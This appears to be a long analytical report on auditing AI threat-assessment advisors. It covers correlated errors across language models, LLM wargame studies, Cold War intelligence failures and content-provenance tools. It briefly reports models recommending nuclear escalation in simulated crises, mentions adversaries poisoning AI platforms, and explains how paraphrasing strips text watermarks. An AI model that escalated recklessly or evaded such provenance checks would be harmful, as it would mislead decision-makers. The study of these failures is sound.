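An AI coder with a high accuracy score may still be unreliable. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that code political events from written rules. Better rules made the models more accurate, but not correspondingly reliable when the researchers altered the task. An auditor should therefore measure a coder's accuracy on a standard test and also check how its answers change when the wording changes slightly.

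The public record for the three measures, with the keyword index for comparison, looks like this:

| Measure | Material | Reader | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword index of Iacoviello and Tong | Three American newspapers | Fixed search terms | Error rates for the method, from earlier work |
| AI-GPR (Iacoviello and Tong) | The same three newspapers | GPT-4o-mini | Human scores for 1,050 articles |
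| LGPT (Ioannou and colleagues) | Newspapers from four European countries | EuroBERT, then GPT-4o | Tests of EuroBERT, no human check of GPT-4o's labels |
| Atlas GPR, Events version (GDELT Cloud) | Online news from many countries | Probably an OpenAI model, version not given | Repeat coding of 59 events |

All three AI-read measures appear to depend on OpenAI's models, though three examples can't show what share of all tension indicators does. If an auditor combined these three with the keyword index and a satellite image to form a baseline, and accepted a warning when three of the five read high, one misreading common to OpenAI's models could trigger a false alarm. The structural cut in He and Yu's method would then be 1. The different versions and instructions make such a misreading less likely to affect all three, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

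### What is known about analysts' tools

An analyst's report is a harder case because a person wrote it and may have used AI for only one step. The uses documented so far, together with the CIA's plans for AI assistants, cover most steps of the work. In a U.S. Army War College podcast (2026), two military intelligence officers, Kelly Ihme and Michael Moore, discuss AI as an essential tool for sorting large volumes of public information. The War College's summary also quotes a warning that adversaries are good at "polluting specific AI platforms" to make them produce false information, but it does not name the platforms.

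Private institutions use AI for similar tasks. *Risk detection through LLMs* describes a European banking group whose system processes millions of media articles a day. Language models score each article for relevance, check whether it contains anything new, and write summaries. The results go to the group's early warning system and, through email briefings and dashboards, to staff who monitor credit, liquidity and geopolitical risks.

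Each of these steps can introduce a different error. A relevance filter can wrongly exclude a report, so the analyst never sees it. A novelty filter could discard a second, independent account of an incident because it resembles the first, and the auditor would lose corroboration. A summary can misreport a confrontation as an exchange of fire. An analyst who opens the original article can correct the summary, but has no reason to look for an article that the filter removed. If several offices use the same filter, their reports may all omit the same evidence, even though each analyst reasoned independently.

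Central banks are also testing AI on reports written by experts. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* covers a study in which researchers used GPT-based models to assess two decades of the ECB's Financial Stability Reviews. The ECB also introduced SPOT, an indicator that uses language models and financial news to estimate the severity and probability of various threats to financial stability. According to the study, SPOT showed elevated risk before several geopolitical and economic disruptions, though the ECB stresses that such tools should only complement other methods.

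An economist might cite a tension index produced by an AI model in a report on financial risks, and a second model might then read the report and raise its own estimate of danger. Someone who saw the index, the report and the second estimate would count three signs of tension, although the last two partly repeat the first. There is no evidence that this has happened at the ECB, but the bank would need to record the inputs of each report to rule it out.

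These accounts show that analysts and risk managers use AI to select, summarise and interpret news, but not how concentrated the suppliers are. Intelligence services have security reasons to keep their tools secret, and a product with its own name may run on a model from a well-known developer. Ten agencies with ten different products could therefore be using the same model or ten different ones. We can't infer which from the overlap among published indices, because economists may choose a cheap public model that an intelligence service would not allow on its networks.

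Even if this information isn't public, an auditor with the right clearance can ask which model and version the analyst used for each report in the baseline, for which steps, and whether anyone read the original documents. The auditor would then know which reports to treat as one source until someone has tested whether they share errors. The auditor needs the same information about the advisor. An advisor that runs on an OpenAI model would rely on the same company's models as AI-GPR and LGPT, and even one that runs on another company's model might make some of the same mistakes.

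## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The tension indices with published methods rely mostly on OpenAI's models. An auditor could add indicators that use other developers' models, but this would help only if those models make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this mainly on exam-style questions with known answers, and less directly in simulated crises.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

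*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two leaderboards, which publish models' results on standard tests. HuggingFace's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. A Helm question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, random choices would match about 13% of the time, but the average was 42%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5%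 of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would by chance.

More accurate models had more similar errors. According to the team's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both miss. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Better models may still share fewer mistakes in total, because they miss fewer questions. If two weak models both miss 200 questions and give the same wrong answer to half of them, they share 100 mistakes. If two stronger models both miss 50 and match on 80%, they share 40. An auditor who switches to stronger models may therefore see fewer errors, but should expect several models to share those that remain.

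Shared errors can also hide evidence. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same job applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so error does not explain the whole difference. But if 20 offices filter news with different models, some reports may similarly reach none of them.

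Asking the same model again reveals even less. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) asked GPT-4o nine reading questions 1,200 times each, without giving it the passages. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

### Why the developer's name is a weak guide

When two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than chance predicts, even if they are unrelated. An auditor therefore can't assume that models from different companies are independent. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, when both models were wrong, two from the same company gave the same answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. On HuggingFace, the difference was about 7 points, with another 8 if the models had the same base architecture.

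Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Bradley compared 37 models on a harder test and found that Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct made markedly different errors from every other model, including its successor, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. A shared developer is still a reason to suspect shared errors, but knowing that two models come from different developers provides little evidence that their errors are independent.

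Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models make the same mistakes. They gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, ten sets of test questions and asked each question five times. For each pair of models, they took every combination of answers to the same question in which at least one answer was wrong, and counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer.

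Tieman and Markou then removed the agreement they would expect by chance. Suppose each of two models is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9% of cases and at least one would be wrong in 51%, so both would be wrong in about 18% of the cases where at least one is. Some questions also have an especially tempting wrong option, which makes wrong answers more likely to match, so Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers match. If the estimate is one half, identical errors would be expected by chance in about 9% of the cases where at least one model is wrong. A pair with an actual rate of 20% exceeds that by 11 points out of a possible 91, which gives a score of 0.12. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

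To find out which differences between models predict fewer shared failures, Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and as sequences of text. For the second measure, they used a file-compression program, which needs less space to store two texts together if they share patterns. Texts may compress well together just because they contain similar characters, so they repeated the measurement with each text scrambled and subtracted the part that similar characters alone could explain.

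On all ten sets of questions, pairs of models that differed more on the compression-based measure tended to share fewer failures. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average shared-failure score fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. When Tieman and Markou grouped pairs by difference in meaning instead, the scores at the two ends were almost the same, 0.141 and 0.139. Two models can therefore express different ideas in ordinary answers and still fail on the same questions.

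The compression measure could help an auditor choose between models whose inner workings are secret, since it needs only their answers. But the relationship is weak, and even the pairs of models that differed most failed together more often than they would by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way makes better decisions.

Their result also makes a well-known finding about open-ended answers less useful for audits. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, American and Chinese models converged on similar phrases and images, and most compared time to a river. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original test was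 too easy because it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. It attributes much of the similarity to the models answering the same question. Some similarity remained, and the paper leaves open whether the "hivemind" is real. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because similar wording is a poor measure of shared error.

### How much is a second model worth?

Multiple-choice tests show whether two answers match, but not how far off they are or in which direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) used estimation questions, whose answers are numbers that nobody can simply look up. The study collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models and measured each error in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of +1.

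Across the questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For answers from two different models, it was 0.591. By the formula for the effective number of sources, thirty answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones. The same formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out:

| Number of answers | Worth if all come from one model | Worth if each comes from a different model |
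|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.58 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 1.65 |

A second model is clearly worth more than a second answer from the same model, but the tenth and thirtieth models add very little.

All 15 models also overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, so no average of their answers could be correct in either range. This shared tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a typical model repeated on a given question. Most of the rest was specific to the question, so it is harder to correct with a general adjustment.

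Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of copies of one model see one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds of revision, the spread of answers within a typical team had shrunk by 93%, but the members' shared error had barely changed. A panel of AI analysts built this way would look much more certain after a discussion without being more accurate. A technical fault prevented the researchers from drawing conclusions about discussion between different models.

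Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but no mixture significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Adding weaker models may therefore be a waste of effort if the goal is the best single estimate. A weaker model that disagrees with the best one can still help an auditor discover when the best model is wrong.

These models were small or medium-sized, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning, so the figure of 1.65 may not hold for the strongest current systems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different task, and estimates that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About half of the mistakes on those items were false findings of "contradiction",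 although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. This kind of error should especially worry an auditor, because models that all tend to report a contradiction, or a threat, will produce unanimous false alarms.

### Faulty answer keys and hard questions

Some of these apparent errors may be correct answers. If the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. In Kim and colleagues' hiring test, an unusual human rating could make all the models seem to err in the same direction.

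Fortuna and Bertalanič checked whether faulty answer keys made the models appear to share mistakes. They flagged a question if the models' estimates were close together but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. This caught 29 of the 529 questions. The researchers could independently check the values for four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. However, removing all 29 reduced the average error that the models had in common by only 5.3%, so faulty keys can't be the main explanation. The check would have missed smaller mistakes in the key, but it may also have removed questions on which the models really did make the same mistake.

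Hard questions are more difficult to rule out as a cause of shared mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee showed that separately written programs fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Tieman and Markou's correction allows for tempting wrong options but not for differences in difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate. Two models that both fail on the hardest fifth of a test would get a high similarity score even if they had nothing else in common.

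The right remedy for a shared error depends on its cause. If a troop movement is ambiguous to everyone, human analysts will misjudge it too, and the auditor needs better evidence. But a human reader could correct a misconception that the models all learned from similar text.

The benchmark studies can't distinguish these causes because they didn't test groups of people on the same questions. The OpenAI models tested for the AI-GPR index agreed with one another more than would be expected from their agreement with human scores, which suggests that part of the cause lies in the models themselves.

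An exam question is also a poor substitute for a threat assessment. It usually tests what a model already knows, whereas an analyst gives the model a set of reports and asks what they mean. A model with correct knowledge can still be misled by a false report, but good reports could prevent errors that it would make from memory.

Even within Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the correlation between different models depended on the questions. It was 0.56 on problems from a school science competition and 0.37 when the models guessed how many objects were in a container, though there were only 15 of those questions. The correlation may therefore not be 0.59 for border incidents.

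### How do models behave in simulated crises?

The best-known early experiments date from 2024. In wargames between invented countries, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced the models that both studies tested.

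*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and several Chinese ones. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

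In an escalation scenario, each model recommended no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. ERNIE chose the nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly in their mix of answers. The developer's country was again a poor predictor of a model's answers, since ERNIE and GLM are both Chinese.

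The models were more alike on other subjects. They almost always advised against a country seeking its own nuclear weapons, and no two models differed significantly. In escalation scenarios, too, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats much more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The average rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States.

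The North Korean result shows how different models could lean the same way in an audit. If the models also expect nuclear threats when an analyst asks what North Korea will *do*, an advisor and a baseline that use different models will both rate a crisis there as more dangerous. That rating could be accurate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues stress that they can't call the difference a bias without a neutral standard, and their scenarios have no correct answers or human answers for comparison.

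The large differences in escalation also don't show that the models are independent. One model may recommend nuclear threats three times as often as another, yet both may do so in the same scenarios. An auditor would then find that the two models' readings differ on average but rise and fall together. Jensen and colleagues compared the models' overall mixes of answers, which can't show whether this happens. They have published the individual answers, so other researchers could check how closely the models' choices move together across scenarios.

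Some apparent disagreement between models is random variation in their answers. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An auditor who asks two models once each may therefore mistake random variation for a real difference between them.

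*AI Arms and Influence* reports 21 games in which AI models faced a crisis that developed over many turns. None of the three models ever made concessions, but otherwise they behaved quite differently. On an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude Sonnet 4 typically peaked at about 850, whether or not the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline.

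Tests in calm conditions could mislead an auditor. Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the open-ended games, but both escalated to nearly the same level in the games with deadlines. There were only nine open-ended games and twelve with deadlines, and the scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Even so, an auditor who wants models that will behave differently in a crisis needs to compare them under similar pressure.

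Both studies mainly measure what models recommend or do, not how they assess threats. The forecasts in *AI Arms and Influence* come closer, because the models predicted their opponent's action before each move. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average. In games with deadlines, both Claude and Gemini inferred from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would hold back again, shortly before it escalated and defeated them.

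In these games, the models' shared mistake was to underestimate danger. This suggests that aggressive models don't necessarily exaggerate threats. However, the examples come from a handful of games, and the opponents were AI models, which may not behave like governments.

### What can an auditor infer from several models?

Using models from different developers is still better than asking one model repeatedly. If two models consistently disagree, at least one is wrong, so a person should read the original reports. To distinguish consistent disagreement from random variation, the auditor should ask each model the same question several times and compare their usual answers.

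Agreement among AI models is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent readers. Until someone has measured the models' errors on similar incidents, it is safest to assume that several models provide little more evidence than one. A low average correlation between their errors would not be enough to justify more confidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) distinguishes judges that fail together in general from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. For example, five models might make different mistakes about trade disputes but all misread the same kind of military exercise.

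An auditor also can't solve the problem by having another model check the rest. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct whenever they had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed. An AI checker could therefore approve an inflated warning and reject the only correct assessment.

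## Are an adversary's perceptions an independent check?

Since AI models tend to share mistakes, an auditor may want a judgement from outside their own government and press. The adversary's view of the crisis is an obvious candidate. A rival government has its own spies and satellites, and no interest in making another country's AI advisor look accurate. It also knows things outsiders don't. In the border incident between Ostrel and Varn, for example, Varn's commanders can ask their patrol whether it fired.

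Auditors can rarely read a rival's assessments, so they infer them from speeches, alerts, troop movements and the occasional defector. If Varn seems calm, that is some evidence against the advisor's warning. Alarm in Varn is harder to interpret. Ostrel's minister wants to know whether Varn is about to attack, but Varn's alarm is about what Ostrel might do. That fear still increases the danger of war, since a frightened government may strike first.

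Varn's alarm is also a poor check if analysts in both countries read the same false reports or use similar AI models, or if Varn is only reacting to Ostrel's own alert.

### How the KGB searched for signs of war

In May 1981 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and KGB head Yuri Andropov told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They announced Project RYaN, named after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme from KGB and East German documents.

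In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of twenty tasks. Officers had to identify likely evacuation sites, find out how much blood the blood banks held, and watch military bases, senior officials, and the heads of churches and banks. By 1986 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned the White House car park. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) mentions others, such as officials suddenly leaving dinners and the mass slaughter of livestock.

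Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said officers had to report alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". Headquarters took the reports seriously and demanded more. Soviet leaders' belief that the West might attack thus produced reports that seemed to confirm it.

Such a long list of ambiguous signs would have produced regular alarms even if every officer had reported honestly. The Stasi, East Germany's security service, thought it could at least partly monitor 226 of the indicators. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a month without danger, about eleven would appear in such a month on average. Headquarters could learn little from eleven alarming reports unless it knew how many to expect in peacetime.

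Several indicators could also rise together for one innocent reason. NATO's exercises in autumn 1983, and the training for them, involved an airlift of 16,000 American troops under radio silence, staff in protective suits, and a new format for nuclear orders. Schaefer and colleagues point out that RYaN's catalogue included signs of all these kinds. An officer who reported each of them would have counted the same series of exercises three times.

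People inside the programme worried about false alarms too. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence, spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". His East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, wanted continual checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. Some later reports were sober, and the KGB correctly described NATO's 1987 nuclear exercise as a simulation.

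### How close was war in 1983?

NATO rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war in its Able Archer 83 exercise, from 7 to 11 November 1983. Gordievsky later recalled telegrams from Moscow suggesting that the countdown to a real attack might have begun. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

In May 1984, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that Soviet statements to the contrary were propaganda. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, criticised that judgement as far too confident. It concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike increasingly likely, and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". Fischer (1997), in a study for the CIA, also considered the Soviet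 fear closer to genuine than staged.

Miles argues that Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack. RYaN was still a research project, and a month before the exercise the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the fundamental decisions about it had yet to be made. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war, and Soviet officers were monitoring NATO's nuclear communications. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise entered its nuclear phase. At its next meeting the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, discussed only domestic matters.

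Miles also found that the argument that war nearly broke out depends heavily on Gordievsky. Four books contain versions of his account, and later writers cited them, so his memory came to look like several sources, much as had happened with Martino's forged file.

However, some of the evidence for Soviet fear does not come from him. The advisory board also knew of the alerts and of secret Soviet directives. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released a speech by Andropov and other Soviet papers that it says confirm senior officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use the exercises as cover for a first strike. So some of the fear was probably real, but there is little evidence that it nearly led to war. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so historians can't yet settle the question.

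An auditor who considers a rival's judgement should ask where it came from. Rupp worked inside NATO and could see its plans, whereas an officer counting parked cars could only guess at them. Rupp's report that NATO was not preparing for war was strong independent evidence, as a warning from a source like him would have been.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board also gave advice that is useful even if Miles is right about 1983. It told analysts to list each plausible explanation of a rival's behaviour, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose analysts think there is a 60% chance that a rival's alarm is propaganda, a 25% chance that it comes from a domestic power struggle, and a 15% chance that it is genuine fear. If wrongly dismissing either of the first two explanations would do 1 unit of harm and wrongly dismissing genuine fear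 would do 20, the expected harm from dismissing each is 0.6 for propaganda, 0.25 for the power struggle and 3 for genuine fear. Analysts should therefore take the most care not to dismiss genuine fear, even though it is the least likely explanation.

### What do rival intelligence services read, and with which models?

Chinese military analysts use much of the same material as Western ones. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023) describes how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gathers military intelligence from the open internet on a large scale. A false article could therefore mislead analysts in Beijing and an AI advisor in Washington at the same time.

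It is harder to find out which AI models the PLA uses. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, studied published research, patents, procurement records and companies' statements. She judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry have built intelligence tools on both foreign and Chinese models, but the evidence for particular tools varies in strength:

| Purpose | Models named | Evidence |
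|---|---|---|
| Analysing military OSINT | Meta's Llama 13B | Research paper by the tool's developers, 2024 |
| Writing Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen and others | Patent application, 2024 |
| Turning internet data into event datasets | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | Patent application, 2024 |
| Supporting every stage of intelligence work | ChatGLM | Patent, granted in 2025 |
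| Analysing internet data and writing reports | An unspecified large model | Procurement notice, 2025 |
| Searching OSINT and compiling reports for military customers | DeepSeek | Claims by the supplier, TRS |

A patent describes a design that may never have been used, a procurement notice shows only what a buyer wanted, and suppliers have reason to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, also conclude from procurement documents that the PLA is adopting DeepSeek. But the procurement records that Haver examined don't show whether the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence.

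The evidence is more direct for China-linked groups that spread propaganda online. These groups use generative AI to collect data and draft internal reports, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025), which draws partly on disclosures by OpenAI, a company that can see how people use its products. FDD's *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence* (2025) covers an OpenAI report on operations that combined influence with intelligence gathering. These users may have no connection with the analysts who advise China's leaders on the danger of war.

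Russia's military also adapts American, Chinese and European open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. However, it still treats text analysis and higher-level decision support as secondary and experimental. A US Army paper, T2COM (2025), reports that Russia mainly uses AI on the battlefield to process data, and mentions that it is exploring AI tools for nuclear command and control.

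The system in the patent for event datasets most closely resembles the indices in a Western baseline, because it and AI-GPR both rely on an OpenAI model. If the PLA used such a system, a Chinese dataset and an American index might contain the same errors about the same articles. However, Haver's evidence ends in May 2025, and both sides may have changed models since.

Chinese models would not necessarily make different mistakes, because knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting its errors. Haver also warns that models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could strengthen a reported tendency in China's intelligence services to assume the worst about foreigners. This is a forecast, and nobody has measured the effect. If she is right, a Chinese model and a Western advisor could both exaggerate a threat for unrelated reasons, and an auditor might take their agreement as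 evidence that the threat was as serious as they claimed.

Chinese researchers have recognised many of these risks. Staff at the PLA's Academy of Military Science warned in 2023 that rivals could use generative AI to fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. In 2024, others at the academy and their civilian co-authors judged existing language models unsuitable for direct use in OSINT because they hallucinate too much. Researchers at a police university warned that AI-generated "false information pollution" could disrupt OSINT work. These warnings may make Chinese analysts more careful, but may also lead them to reject authentic evidence as fake.

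Russian commanders may be receiving false reports from their own troops. Since June 2026, Russian sources have posted many AI-altered videos of soldiers raising flags in places in Ukraine that Russia had not captured. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* suggests that some units may be using the videos to persuade their superiors that they have met deadlines. This is an inference by outside analysts, who also think the videos may be meant for the public. If the inference is correct, these units are misleading their superiors much as KGB officers did when they sent Moscow the reports it wanted.

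No public case appears to show that an AI error inflated a rival government's estimate of the danger of war. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders seldom see such estimates.

### From a false report to a real crisis

Even if Varn uses no AI at all, it can react to Ostrel's alert, so the auditor has to judge the advisor's first warning separately from the present danger. Here is how the reports might develop in the border incident:

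1. A false report of a shooting circulates. The auditor reports a single unconfirmed claim, tries to find its root source, and records what Varn's forces were doing beforehand.
2. The advisor raises its rating to high. The auditor reports that the warning depends on that one claim and that Varn's behaviour hasn't changed.
3. Ostrel puts a brigade on alert. The auditor records the exact time, because anything Varn does afterwards may be a response. The danger has already increased a little, since more soldiers are now ready to fight.
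4. Varn moves vehicles to the river. The auditor reports that the movement is real and the danger greater, but that it adds no support for the first warning unless Varn had begun to prepare before Ostrel's alert. The report should also cover other explanations, such as a show of strength or a planned attack, and the harm from wrongly dismissing each.
5. The advisor treats the vehicles as confirmation, and ministers consider sending a second brigade. The auditor reports that a high rating may now be correct even though the first one was unsupported, and that another brigade could provoke another move by Varn.
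6. An investigator proves that the shooting never happened. The auditor reports that the first warning had no basis, but keeps the current estimate of danger until the forces on both sides stand down. The auditor also lists the measures that each government took because of the false report, so that leaders know what they could offer to reverse.

A simple calculation shows why exposing the false report doesn't end the crisis. Suppose the report raises Ostrel's alert level by 20 points for as long as Ostrel's government believes it. In each round, Varn raises its alert level by 0.9 points for every point that Ostrel is above normal, and Ostrel then responds to Varn in the same way. Ostrel is 20 points above normal in the first round and about 36 in the second. If the investigator exposes the report before the third round, the original 20 points disappear, but Ostrel still responds to Varn and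 remains about 29 points above normal. Two rounds later, it is still 19 points above normal, nearly as much as when the report first appeared.

The numbers are invented, and an honest conversation between the two governments could calm things much faster. But Varn might take Ostrel's explanation for a trick, and neither army would want to stand down first. Varn has also learned that Ostrel will mobilise because of a rumour, so it has good reason to stay on guard. If each side answered every point of tension with more than one of its own, tension would keep rising after the false report was exposed.

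In 1983 the American side did not respond to the Soviet alert. Miles reports that Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the officers in charge had chosen correctly, but by instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean. Holding back would have been dangerous if the Soviet Union had been preparing an attack. An auditor's report at the fourth step would give officers in that position a better basis for the decision.

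## What can provenance checks establish?

Before judging the reported shooting at the river, Ostrel's auditor has to check the report's provenance, which is the record of where it came from and what people or software did to it on the way. Provenance can help the auditor learn whether someone used AI to make or alter an item and where a claim first appeared, but that doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

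Whether a video is authentic is a separate question from whether the event it shows took place. During the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video as footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish. Fact-checkers matched the buildings to the real street and declared the video genuine, while specialists who examined it with AI tools found blurred patches and an odd-looking blast. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* describes the case as unsolved, but nobody denies that the strike took place. An event dataset that records a strike on that street is therefore correct whether or not the video is authentic. Conversely, an authentic photograph can have a false caption, which no test for AI would detect.

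| Question | Useful checks | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone make or alter this item with AI? | Signed content records, watermarks, AI detectors | Whether the event happened |
| Where did this claim first appear? | Citations, timestamps, shared errors | Whether the first source was right |
| Is the claim true? | Original documents, witnesses, other cameras and sensors | What the event means for the danger of war |

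### Signed content records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed records that travel with a file. For a photograph, the process works like this:

1. The camera or image generator computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other information, such as the time, the device, and whether AI produced the picture.
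3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a company, such as the camera's manufacturer.
4. If someone edits the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed record and keeps the old one.
5. Anyone who receives the file can compute the hash again, compare it with the recorded one, and check the signature against a list of trusted certificates.

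A valid signature shows that the picture hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the information in the record is true, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen that displays a fake. If SalamPix had signed its fake pictures from Iran, the signatures would only have shown that SalamPix vouched for them. Even so, picture editors could have seen that the copies from four German and Dutch suppliers all came from one agency.

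Signatures almost never fail by chance, but the records often disappear. If someone crops or compresses a picture with software that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. Many websites delete the record when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot is a new file without one. In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) note that few organisations use these records so far and suggest that photo agencies could start by requiring them.

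### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a file loses its signed record. An image generator can add a faint pattern to the pixels, and a detector that knows the pattern can look for it. Designers usually spread the pattern across the whole picture so that it survives cropping and moderate compression. Stronger changes, such as redrawing the picture with another model, can remove it. Visible logos are much easier to remove because anyone can crop them out.

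Text watermarks rely on word choice. In a design by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), a language model uses the preceding word and a secret rule to divide its vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words. It then slightly favours the green ones. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. In ordinary text of *n* words, about *n*/2 will be green by chance. If a detector counts *G* green words, it calculates

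*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

If 150 of 200 words are green, *z* is about 7.1, which fewer than one in a trillion ordinary texts would reach. If someone then paraphrases the text and only 30% of the original word pairs survive, the expected number of green words falls to 115 and *z* to 2.1, which about one in 60 ordinary texts would reach. A 1,000-word text paraphrased to the same degree would still have a *z* of 4.7, so paraphrasing hides the watermark better in short texts than in long ones. Translation removes this kind of watermark because it replaces every word.

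### Why a missing mark proves little

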